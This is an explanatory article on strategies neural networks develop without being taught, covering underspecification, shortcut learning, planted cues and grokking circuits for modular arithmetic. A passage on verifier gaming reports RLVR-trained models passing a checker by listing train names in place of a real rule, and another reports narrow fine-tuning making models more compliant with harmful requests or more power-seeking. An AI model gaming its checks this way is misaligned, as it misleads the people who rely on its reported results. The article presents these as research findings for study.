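# Heuristics and strategies that models develop without being trained to use them

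## What training specifies and what it leaves open

Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, and a training procedure that adjusts its weights (often billions of numbers) until its outputs score well. They do not choose the steps the finished network takes to get from an input to an output.

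A network's strategy is the steps it follows, and a heuristic is a simple strategy that is right on many inputs but not all. Networks regularly develop strategies that no label, demonstration or reward specified, some useful and some alarming. For example, a network trained only on addition problems and their answers has to develop its own method of adding, and a chatbot fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Both can happen because training constrains a model less tightly than people might infer from its test scores.

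### The training signal, stage by stage

Developers usually train large language models in stages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists these as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and an alignment stage that often uses reinforcement learning.

During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually does. That token is the only training signal, meaning the only information used to score the model's prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Given the first four words, the model should assign its highest probability to "jumps", and given the first five, to "over". Formally,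 training maximises the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, and the training signal is now each successive token of the example response.

Reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The model writes its own attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes it, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer. The common outcome-based form gives a single reward for the whole attempt. The simplest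 algorithm in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) samples answers, discards those with zero reward, fine-tunes the model on the rest and repeats. GRPO, a widely used alternative, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt.

Training stages differ greatly in how much they specify. A 500-token demonstration supplies 500 targets, while an attempt of the same length under RLVR receives a single reward, which is the same whether the model reached the right answer by sound reasoning or by luck. Even a demonstration directly constrains only the steps the model writes out, not the computation inside the network that produces them. No stage provides targets or rewards for inputs that never come up in training.

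### Two labelled examples, four rules

For example, suppose a spam filter takes as input whether an email contains a link and whether its sender is unknown. Each feature is 0 or 1, and so is the label. The training data contain only (0,0) emails, labeled 0, and (1,1) emails, labeled 1.

There are four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules for labelling them. The example (0,0)→0 eliminates half of these, leaving eight, and (1,1)→1 eliminates half of those, leaving four.

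| Rule | (0,0), seen | (1,1), seen | (0,1), unseen | (1,0), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the second feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (both features are 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (at least one is 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The list is complete, because the last two columns contain every possible pair of answers. All four rules fit the training data perfectly, and more copies of the same two emails would not eliminate any of them. The unseen emails are diagnostic inputs, meaning inputs on which rules that agree throughout training give different answers. If the training data also included the label (0,1)→0, "copy the first feature" and AND would both still fit, and only (1,0) could separate them.

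If the developer wanted the model to compute AND, copying the first feature is a heuristic that is correct on three of the four inputs. It is also a shortcut, because it relies on a correlation that holds in training, where the first feature always equals the label, but fails at (1,0).

In general, if m of the N possible inputs are labelled, the labels fix m outputs, and each of the other N − m outputs can be either 0 or 1. So 2^(N−m) rules fit the labels, assuming that the labels are consistent and the network is flexible enough to represent every rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this situation with seven binary features in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*. Seven binary features give 128 possible inputs, so after training on 64 of them, 2^64 rules still fit, or roughly 2 × 10^19.

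They also considered a learner that picks among the fitting rules at random, and it did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. This is because exactly half of the fitting rules output 1 for any unseen input, as the table shows with two 0s and two 1s in each unseen column. A network's success on new inputs must therefore come from its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits equally well. The leading candidate is a preference for simple rules. Language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible sequences of ten tokens, and no corpus covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

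Ordinary testing does not reveal which of the four rules a model has learned. Developers usually test on data held out from training, but held-out emails from the same source are again all (0,0) or (1,1), so all four rules score 100%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named this problem, calling a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. The paper documents such predictors behaving very differently after deployment, in fields including medical imaging and language processing.

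Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that the standard mathematical guarantees bound a rule's error on the training distribution, meaning the inputs that appear in training and how often they appear. Two rules can have similar guarantees and still disagree on other inputs. Their example is a recogniser for strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, a rule that accepts only "01" and "0011" makes no mistakes on those strings, but it rejects "000111" and every longer string that it should accept.

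*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Saul Kripke's argument about rule-following to language models. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both "plus" and "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Since addition has infinitely many inputs, no finite record of answers excludes all such rivals. Testing on out-of-distribution inputs, those that differ from the training inputs in some stated way, only raises the threshold at which a rival rule can diverge from addition. Barman and colleagues conclude that passing a finite set of tests cannot establish that a model has acquired the general rule.

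A finite set of examples is logically consistent with more than one rule. Kripke's sceptic asks what would justify continuing with plus rather than "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. This doesn't imply that a network is as likely to learn quus as plus. Researchers can find out which of two named candidates a network follows by testing it on inputs where the two give different answers, but such tests can rule out only the rivals they thought of.

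### The same function by different means

The four rules in the table are different functions, so for any two of them, some input produces different outputs. Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, its algorithm is the series of steps that computes the function, and its circuit is the part of the network that carries out those steps. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are components of the model or the features it represents, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. These distinctions follow the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: computational, algorithmic and implementational.

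Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different formulas compute it, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 such formulas of limited depth. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR perfectly, and ran every possible sub-network on its own. Eighty-five of these sub-networks reproduced XOR without error. On average, the neurons in each of the 85 could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

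By the usual criteria, more than one algorithm may count as the one a network uses. It is unclear how far this applies to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, up to four, the number of possible explanations fell. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Claims about what a model does on stated inputs are easier to support than claims about how it does it, and the training signal directly constrains only what the model does.

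### Ways for a strategy to be missing from the training signal

"Not in the training signal" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes the training data fit a strategy without requiring it, as in the table. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, reproduced this situation with English grammar. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using only statements for which moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front both give the correct question. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different results, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The main-clause rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On these test sentences, the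 main-clause rule scores 100% and the first-verb rule scores zero. Which rule a model learned depended on what other sentences were in the training mix and, for some mixes, on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

In other cases trainers supply the answers but never show a procedure. Networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) are trained on pairs of numbers and the correct results, and they still develop a method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract algorithm behind circuits that earlier analyses had treated as different. These networks may compute exactly the function the trainers wanted, but the trainers didn't specify how.

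A strategy with no visible role in training can also take over when the inputs change. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. On unfamiliar strings, some of the networks followed a crude heuristic of answering "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. These networks cannot have relied on it for the training distribution, because it mislabels half of the negative examples there and they were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

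Reinforcement learning can produce a strategy that the reward has no term for. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial system of rewriting rules in which, for example, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". They pretrained a model only on single rewrites, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one target letter. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the right letter, whether or not the rewrites in between were legal. The model nevertheless learned to merge legal steps, going from "bae" straight to "a".

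Finally, narrow training can change a model's behaviour in domains that the training didn't cover. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others, after filtering out test questions that mixed traits. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of cooperativeness made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim sentience often made it more power-seeking. On average, the untargeted traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal on new inputs, is closely related.

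### Is any strategy orthogonal to training?

People sometimes call strategies like these "orthogonal" to training. Two directions are orthogonal when movement along one produces no movement along the other, so a strategy that was literally orthogonal to training would stay the same however the training changed.

Mingard and colleagues divide the influences on a trained network into its architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. None of the cases above involves a strategy independent of all three, which would have nothing to produce it. Each influence affects which strategy a model learns. In the bracket experiments, networks with one layer never learned the proper nesting rule, while some with two or three layers did. Weight decay, an optimiser setting that steadily shrinks the weights, eliminated the first-bracket heuristic. In the grammar experiments, Qin and colleagues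 changed which rule the model learned by altering a side task in which it only copied sentences.

The word can still stand for something testable, provided that one says which comparison is meant.

One possible meaning of "without being trained to" is that the strategy is absent from the training data. Checking this requires a known corpus or a full set of saved models from successive stages of training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used saved models to study the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step and which many readers had credited to reinforcement learning. It examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models, the models before that stage, almost never used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand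 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned from such bases on written reasoning began using it. The remaining reinforcement-learning run is unexplained, and it may not be a true exception, because its base model's pretraining data may have included reasoning of this kind. The study traced when the word appeared, which is easier than tracing the habit of rechecking that the word marks.

A strategy might instead be *unreachable from the base model*. The natural test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. On the two hardest groups of rewriting problems, with 16 problems in each, Abdulsalam and colleagues' pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. This large change bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or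 amplifies existing ones. However, "unreachable" is always relative to the number of attempts, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero. Failing a problem 1,024 times in a row shows only that the success rate is probably below about 0.3%.

The last candidate, *unrewarded*, is most often misapplied. The rewriting reward has no term for merged steps, but two fifths of the training problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the 256-token limit. Only attempts that used some kind of shortcut could earn any reward on those problems, so the reward favoured merging. To call a strategy unrewarded in the strict sense, one would have to show that attempts that use it score no better than attempts that don't.

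A model trained on much of the internet may have already seen any strategy it appears to develop, and for commercial models this is hard to rule out. Abdulsalam and colleagues concede that it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was missing from the base model, rare in it, or already present in the pretraining data. Whether a strategy counts as absent also depends on how finely one describes it. They built their pretraining corpus without the rewrite from "bae" to "a", but it contained both of the component steps.

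Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained models on two corpora with about the same overall share of contractions. The contractions tended to occur in chains in one corpus and were more scattered in the other. Reinforcement learning produced far more merged steps in the models pretrained on the corpus with chains. Although the pretraining corpus contained no example of the strategy, it largely determined whether the strategy appeared.

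## Shortcuts that fit the training data

Of the strategies that models develop without being taught, shortcuts come closest to being taught. A shortcut relies on a cue in the training data that fits the labels as well as the intended rule does, and it counts as untaught only because nobody intended the model to learn it.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on out-of-distribution tests, a definition Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that gives the same output as the intended rule on every training input but has a shorter description length, meaning it takes fewer bits to specify. If such a shortcut exists, a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits the data will never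 pick the intended rule.

Suppose a network has to classify diagrams of connected dots, with two dots marked in each. In the positive training examples, the marked dots sit opposite each other on a ring. In the negative examples, they sit on two separate rings. The intended rule checks that both dots are on one ring and half its length apart. A simpler rule checks only whether a path connects them. This rule makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly classifies a ring as positive when the marked dots are neighbours.

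Description length depends on the language used to write the rules, and it is impractical to compute for a large trained network. Experiments on real models therefore rely on the behavioural definition.

### Word overlap as a cue for entailment

The best-known shortcut in language processing comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, a model can do very well by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This crude heuristic correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors".

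In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs with overlapping words. Half of the pairs fit the heuristic that overlap means the first sentence implies the second, and half contradict it. Less than 0.1% of the MNLI training data contradicts this heuristic, so relying on it barely lowers a model's accuracy in training. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the measurement on BERT-base, a small early language model. The model scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the pairs that contradict the heuristic, where guessing would score about 50%.

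Larger pretrained models, fine-tuned for longer, did much better on the misleading entailment pairs. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The smaller model got 9.7% of the misleading pairs right after one pass through the training data, while the larger one got 92.4% right after six passes. Their scores on ordinary MNLI test data differed far less, at 85.9% and 89.3%.

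Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the heuristic as accuracy on the pairs that fit it minus accuracy on the pairs that contradict it. This difference can shrink a lot even when overall accuracy barely improves. With longer training, BERT-base's difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5, while its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model had mostly stopped using the heuristic without finding a good replacement.

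Progress was also much smaller on paraphrase detection, where a model must distinguish "Can a bad person become good?" from "Can a good person become bad?" After six training passes, the larger RoBERTa still got only 23.9% of the misleading pairs right. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples. As evidence, they report that larger models predicted improbable sentences 15–33% better than smaller ones, but probable sentences only 4–8% better, as measured by perplexity, a standard metric.

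Early evidence often suggested that models don't drop such heuristics when they write out their reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight solved examples in the prompt and tested them on HANS. Adding worked reasoning to the examples lowered accuracy on the misleading pairs for eight of the ten models. One version of GPT-3.5 fell from 91% to 57%, and GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58%. CodeLlama, which was trained on a lot of computer code, rose from 69% to 79%. On the task of turning statements into questions, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy on familiar sentence types but not on unfamiliar ones.

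Yuan and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Given three solved examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2-Chat got 3.6% of misleading overlap pairs right when the examples included no reasoning and 66.2% when they did. Without reasoning, this largest version did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter version, which got 75.3% right. One exception was GPT-4, which did somewhat worse with reasoning on one of the HANS heuristics. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and neither tested models that had learned to reason through RLVR, so they don't settle how reasoning itself affects the use of shortcuts.

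### How the mix of sentences selects a rule

Qin and colleagues controlled all of the training data in their question-formation experiments, so their results show more clearly what determines whether a model learns a shortcut or the intended rule. The first-verb rule is linear, meaning it depends only on word order, while the main-clause rule is hierarchical, meaning it depends on how clauses are nested. Half of the training examples came from the copying task, which could use any type of sentence, unlike the training questions.

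Two types of sentence mattered. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end and each verb directly follows its subject, so a network can predict the verbs from neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the extra clause interrupts the main one. The network then has to keep track of which subject still needs a verb, and a tree structure does this more efficiently.

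Every mix produced models that scored 100% on familiar question types. On the diagnostic questions, models that had copied only centre-embedded sentences strongly preferred the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, models consistently followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences didn't strengthen the linear rule, but raised accuracy to about 25%, roughly chance. Right-branching sentences are so uniform that models trained on nothing else did not settle on any general rule.

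Qin and colleagues then varied the diversity of the copied sentences, measured by the number of distinct syntax trees. With a single centre-embedded tree, models formed questions correctly for that structure and similar ones but performed at chance on dissimilar ones, so in effect they had memorised patterns. With many trees, most runs settled on a general rule. With an intermediate number, runs that differed only in their random seed ended up with very different accuracies, and the accuracy of a single run could swing widely during training. They measured these swings by averaging |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|, the absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy between successive saved models, over training.

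Qin and colleagues attribute this instability to competition between memorisation and general rules. At intermediate diversity, there are too many structures to memorise easily but too few to make one general rule clearly preferable, so small differences in initial weights or data order can determine the outcome. A similar instability appears when the data mix sentences that favour different rules. In those experiments, the runs that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100%, even when they had the same data. An average of 50% over many seeds may therefore describe none of the individual models. Qin and colleagues inferred the competition from these scores and didn't trace competing circuits inside the networks.

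### Planted cues in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces give a model more ways to take shortcuts, because it can draw on anything it has already written. Yang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers (about 11 million parameters) to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. All results were taken modulo 10, so only the last digit counted. One model learned from the full trace, with every intermediate step visible. A second, "recursive" model had the same basic design but opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer.

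The full-trace model and the recursive model were both nearly perfect on traces of the lengths seen in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the full-trace model fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model stayed at 99.3%. This shows that the full-trace model had learned something other than the general procedure, but it doesn't show what the model had learned. To find out, Yang and colleagues planted cues that matched the answer throughout training, and then broke that correlation.

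In the first design, an inner expression returns a value z. The outer expression raises z to the fourth power, by squaring it twice, and adds a number y. During training, y is always (z − z⁴) mod 10, so the final answer is always z. For example, if z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which is 1 mod 10, and y is 2, so the correct answer is 3. A model can get this answer by doing the arithmetic or by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace. At test time, y is drawn anew. If y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies still answers 3.

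In another design, the model must say whether a sum is even. During training, the sum is even when the answer token is at an even position in the trace and odd when it is at an odd position, and the test reverses this. In the other four designs, the cues are in a hidden intermediate value or in totals computed from the trace. Each test used 300 expressions.

| Planted cue | Full trace: accuracy in-distribution | Full trace: accuracy with link broken | Full trace: answers matching the cue | Recursive model: accuracy with link broken |
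|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by an inner expression | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate value | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three returned values | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three returned values | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions of returned zeros | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Even or odd position of the answer token | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

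The copied value is the more convincing of the two main cases. There are ten possible answers, so a merely confused model would seldom give the planted one. For the position cue there are only two answers, so every error matches the cue automatically. The evidence there is the accuracy of 9.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

Hiding the earlier trace removes the effect because it removes the cue from the input. When the recursive model works on the outer expression, its input contains the result of the double squaring but not z. That result doesn't determine z, since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when raised to the fourth power modulo 10. Each fresh context also restarts the count of positions, so the model can't use the position in the full trace.

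Yang and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a rule that reads the full trace fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the full-trace rule must answer some subproblem correctly inside a training trace but incorrectly when it stands alone. Otherwise, the full-trace rule would still fit the training data if it were given only the current subproblem each time. It would then be a fitting rule that reads only the subproblem, and shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction.

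The full-trace model learned the cue because nothing in training favored the intended rule over the cue. Lack of capacity does not explain the failure. A transformer that reads the whole trace can simulate the recursive procedure with a modest increase in size, and with enough data the full-trace model matches the recursive one in-distribution.

Isolation is a limited remedy. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training, and the designer has to know in advance which information is irrelevant. Isolation wouldn't help with word overlap, because the cue consists of the same words the model needs to read.

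### Larger models and reasoning training

Evidence from 2026 suggests that scale has weakened some shortcuts and left others in place, and that reasoning training can introduce a new kind.

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in seven models with public weights, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It compared these trips with trips to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible at short range. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Needing the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but did not override the effect of distance. Six of the seven models preferred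 walking when the car wash was 100 metres away, and the strength of that preference didn't decline steadily with model size. The seventh preferred driving because it had little tendency to choose walking for any trip, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

To test commercial models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, that changes whether a hidden constraint applies and so reverses the sensible choice. Testing only one half of each pair would have overstated the models' ability. Claude Opus 4.6 took the constraint into account in essentially all cases where it applied, but also behaved as if it applied in 18% of cases where it didn't. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. The human figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same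 ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99% and 12%, was the only one of ten models to separate the two cases better than the raters did.

Car-wash-like cases remained the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the July 2026 versions of the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Telling four of the models to think step by step made almost no difference to how well they distinguished the paired cases. It seems likely that the models picked up the distance cue as a correlation in their training data, but behavioural results can't show this without access to that data.

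Written reasoning seems to matter more as models get larger. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 models of up to 14 billion parameters on problems with known intermediate steps. Final answers depended more on the written steps as models grew, up to a plateau, and training after pretraining did not change this. However, the models could not do these tasks without the steps. Small transformers take an easier route when one exists. In the synthetic arithmetic of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models skipped reasoning steps more often on problems where one input value gave away the solution.

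Under RLVR, a model's shortcut can exploit the checker instead of the input. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker accepts any answer that labels the given trains correctly, and some models exploited this by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since only a real rule would still work.

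GPT-5 models and Olmo3, which had gone through RLVR, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without RLVR, never did. Lists were much more common on hard problems, with 458 in the upper ten difficulty levels and 40 in the lower ten. GPT-5-mini also produced more lists at higher reasoning effort, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

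GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing the two families doesn't isolate the cause. Helff and colleagues came closer with a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of one base model with the same RLVR procedure but different checkers. With the simple checker, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned if the trains had been renamed, and the gap kept growing. With the checker that renames the trains, the gap stayed near zero. All of this evidence comes from one family of logic puzzles, but it shows that RLVR can produce a shortcut that the other models didn't display, and that a stricter checker can prevent it.

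Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn to use cues planted in the training data. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), the correct answer to each maths problem matched the problem's index number. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these problems with GRPO earned rapidly rising rewards, but failed when the index was missing or misleading. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that the logical consistency of a model's written reasoning, as graded by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10 after reinforcement learning on questions about people's beliefs that contained an easy giveaway to the answer.

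A cue that predicts the right action does not always become a shortcut, though. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run code. In one experiment, some of the factual questions in training, for which searching was useful, carried a meaningless tag. The agent later made many needless searches on maths problems with the same tag. The reverse experiment, with a code-related tag on maths problems in training, produced almost no needless code on one set of factual questions and only a small increase on another. During training, the agent improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at maths, which may be why only the search tag became a shortcut.

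## Arithmetic procedures that no one demonstrated

In arithmetic, networks often learn exactly the right function by a method that nobody showed them, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut has learned the wrong function. Researchers have analyzed the internals of several of these arithmetic networks and found methods that look little like those people learn at school.

### Grokking

Modular addition wraps round at some number p, the modulus, so the answer c is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

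In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4 or that the numbers form a circle.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the unseen pairs, as if it had only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this late jump in test accuracy, called grokking, in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, its discoverer had forgotten to stop a training run before going on holiday.

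### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's method from its weights. The network places each number on several circles at once. On each circle, it adds the angles of the two inputs and finds which answer's angle matches the sum. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.

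To add two angles stored in this way, the network uses identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/p, these are:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last layer then uses the same kind of identity to give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network adds up each candidate's scores across its different frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

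For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. At frequency 1, the angle for 5 is about 257° and the angle for 4 is about 206°. They add up to 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, the angle for 2. The stored values are cos(wa) ≈ −0.22, sin(wa) ≈ −0.97, cos(wb) ≈ −0.90 and sin(wb) ≈ −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 103°. The table shows the scores at two frequencies.

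| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but only by 0.38, because the neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, widens the lead to 1.60, because those neighbours score badly there. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours lie much closer together and a single frequency barely separates them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

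The evidence for this account is unusually strong because it includes experiments on the network as well as patterns in its weights. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores, its error rose sharply. When they kept only those five frequencies, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

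Because they knew the final method, the researchers could also track how it developed. At successive points in training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies. The Fourier circuit formed over the next 8,000 passes, while test performance hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. A follow-up paper, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), explains the delay by describing the memorised solution as noise that hampers the general one until training removes it.

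Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. It argues that weight decay favours the generalising circuit because that circuit produces larger scores from weights of the same total size. A later section covers another account, from singular learning theory.

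Networks use similar methods on related tasks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures also grokked, and it relied on the same trigonometric identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network that learned modular multiplication turns it into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the same remainder that 5 × 4 = 20 leaves. Earlier analyses had found a dense jumble of frequencies, which made multiplication look like an exception, because they didn't use the version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication. Analysis with that version found a few clean frequencies.

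### Clocks and pizzas

Not every network adds the angles this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with p = 59 and found that fairly small changes in design led to a different method. They named the angle-adding method the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza method places the two numbers on the same circles but uses the midpoint between them.

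The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is the average of the two cosines, and a standard identity rewrites it:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

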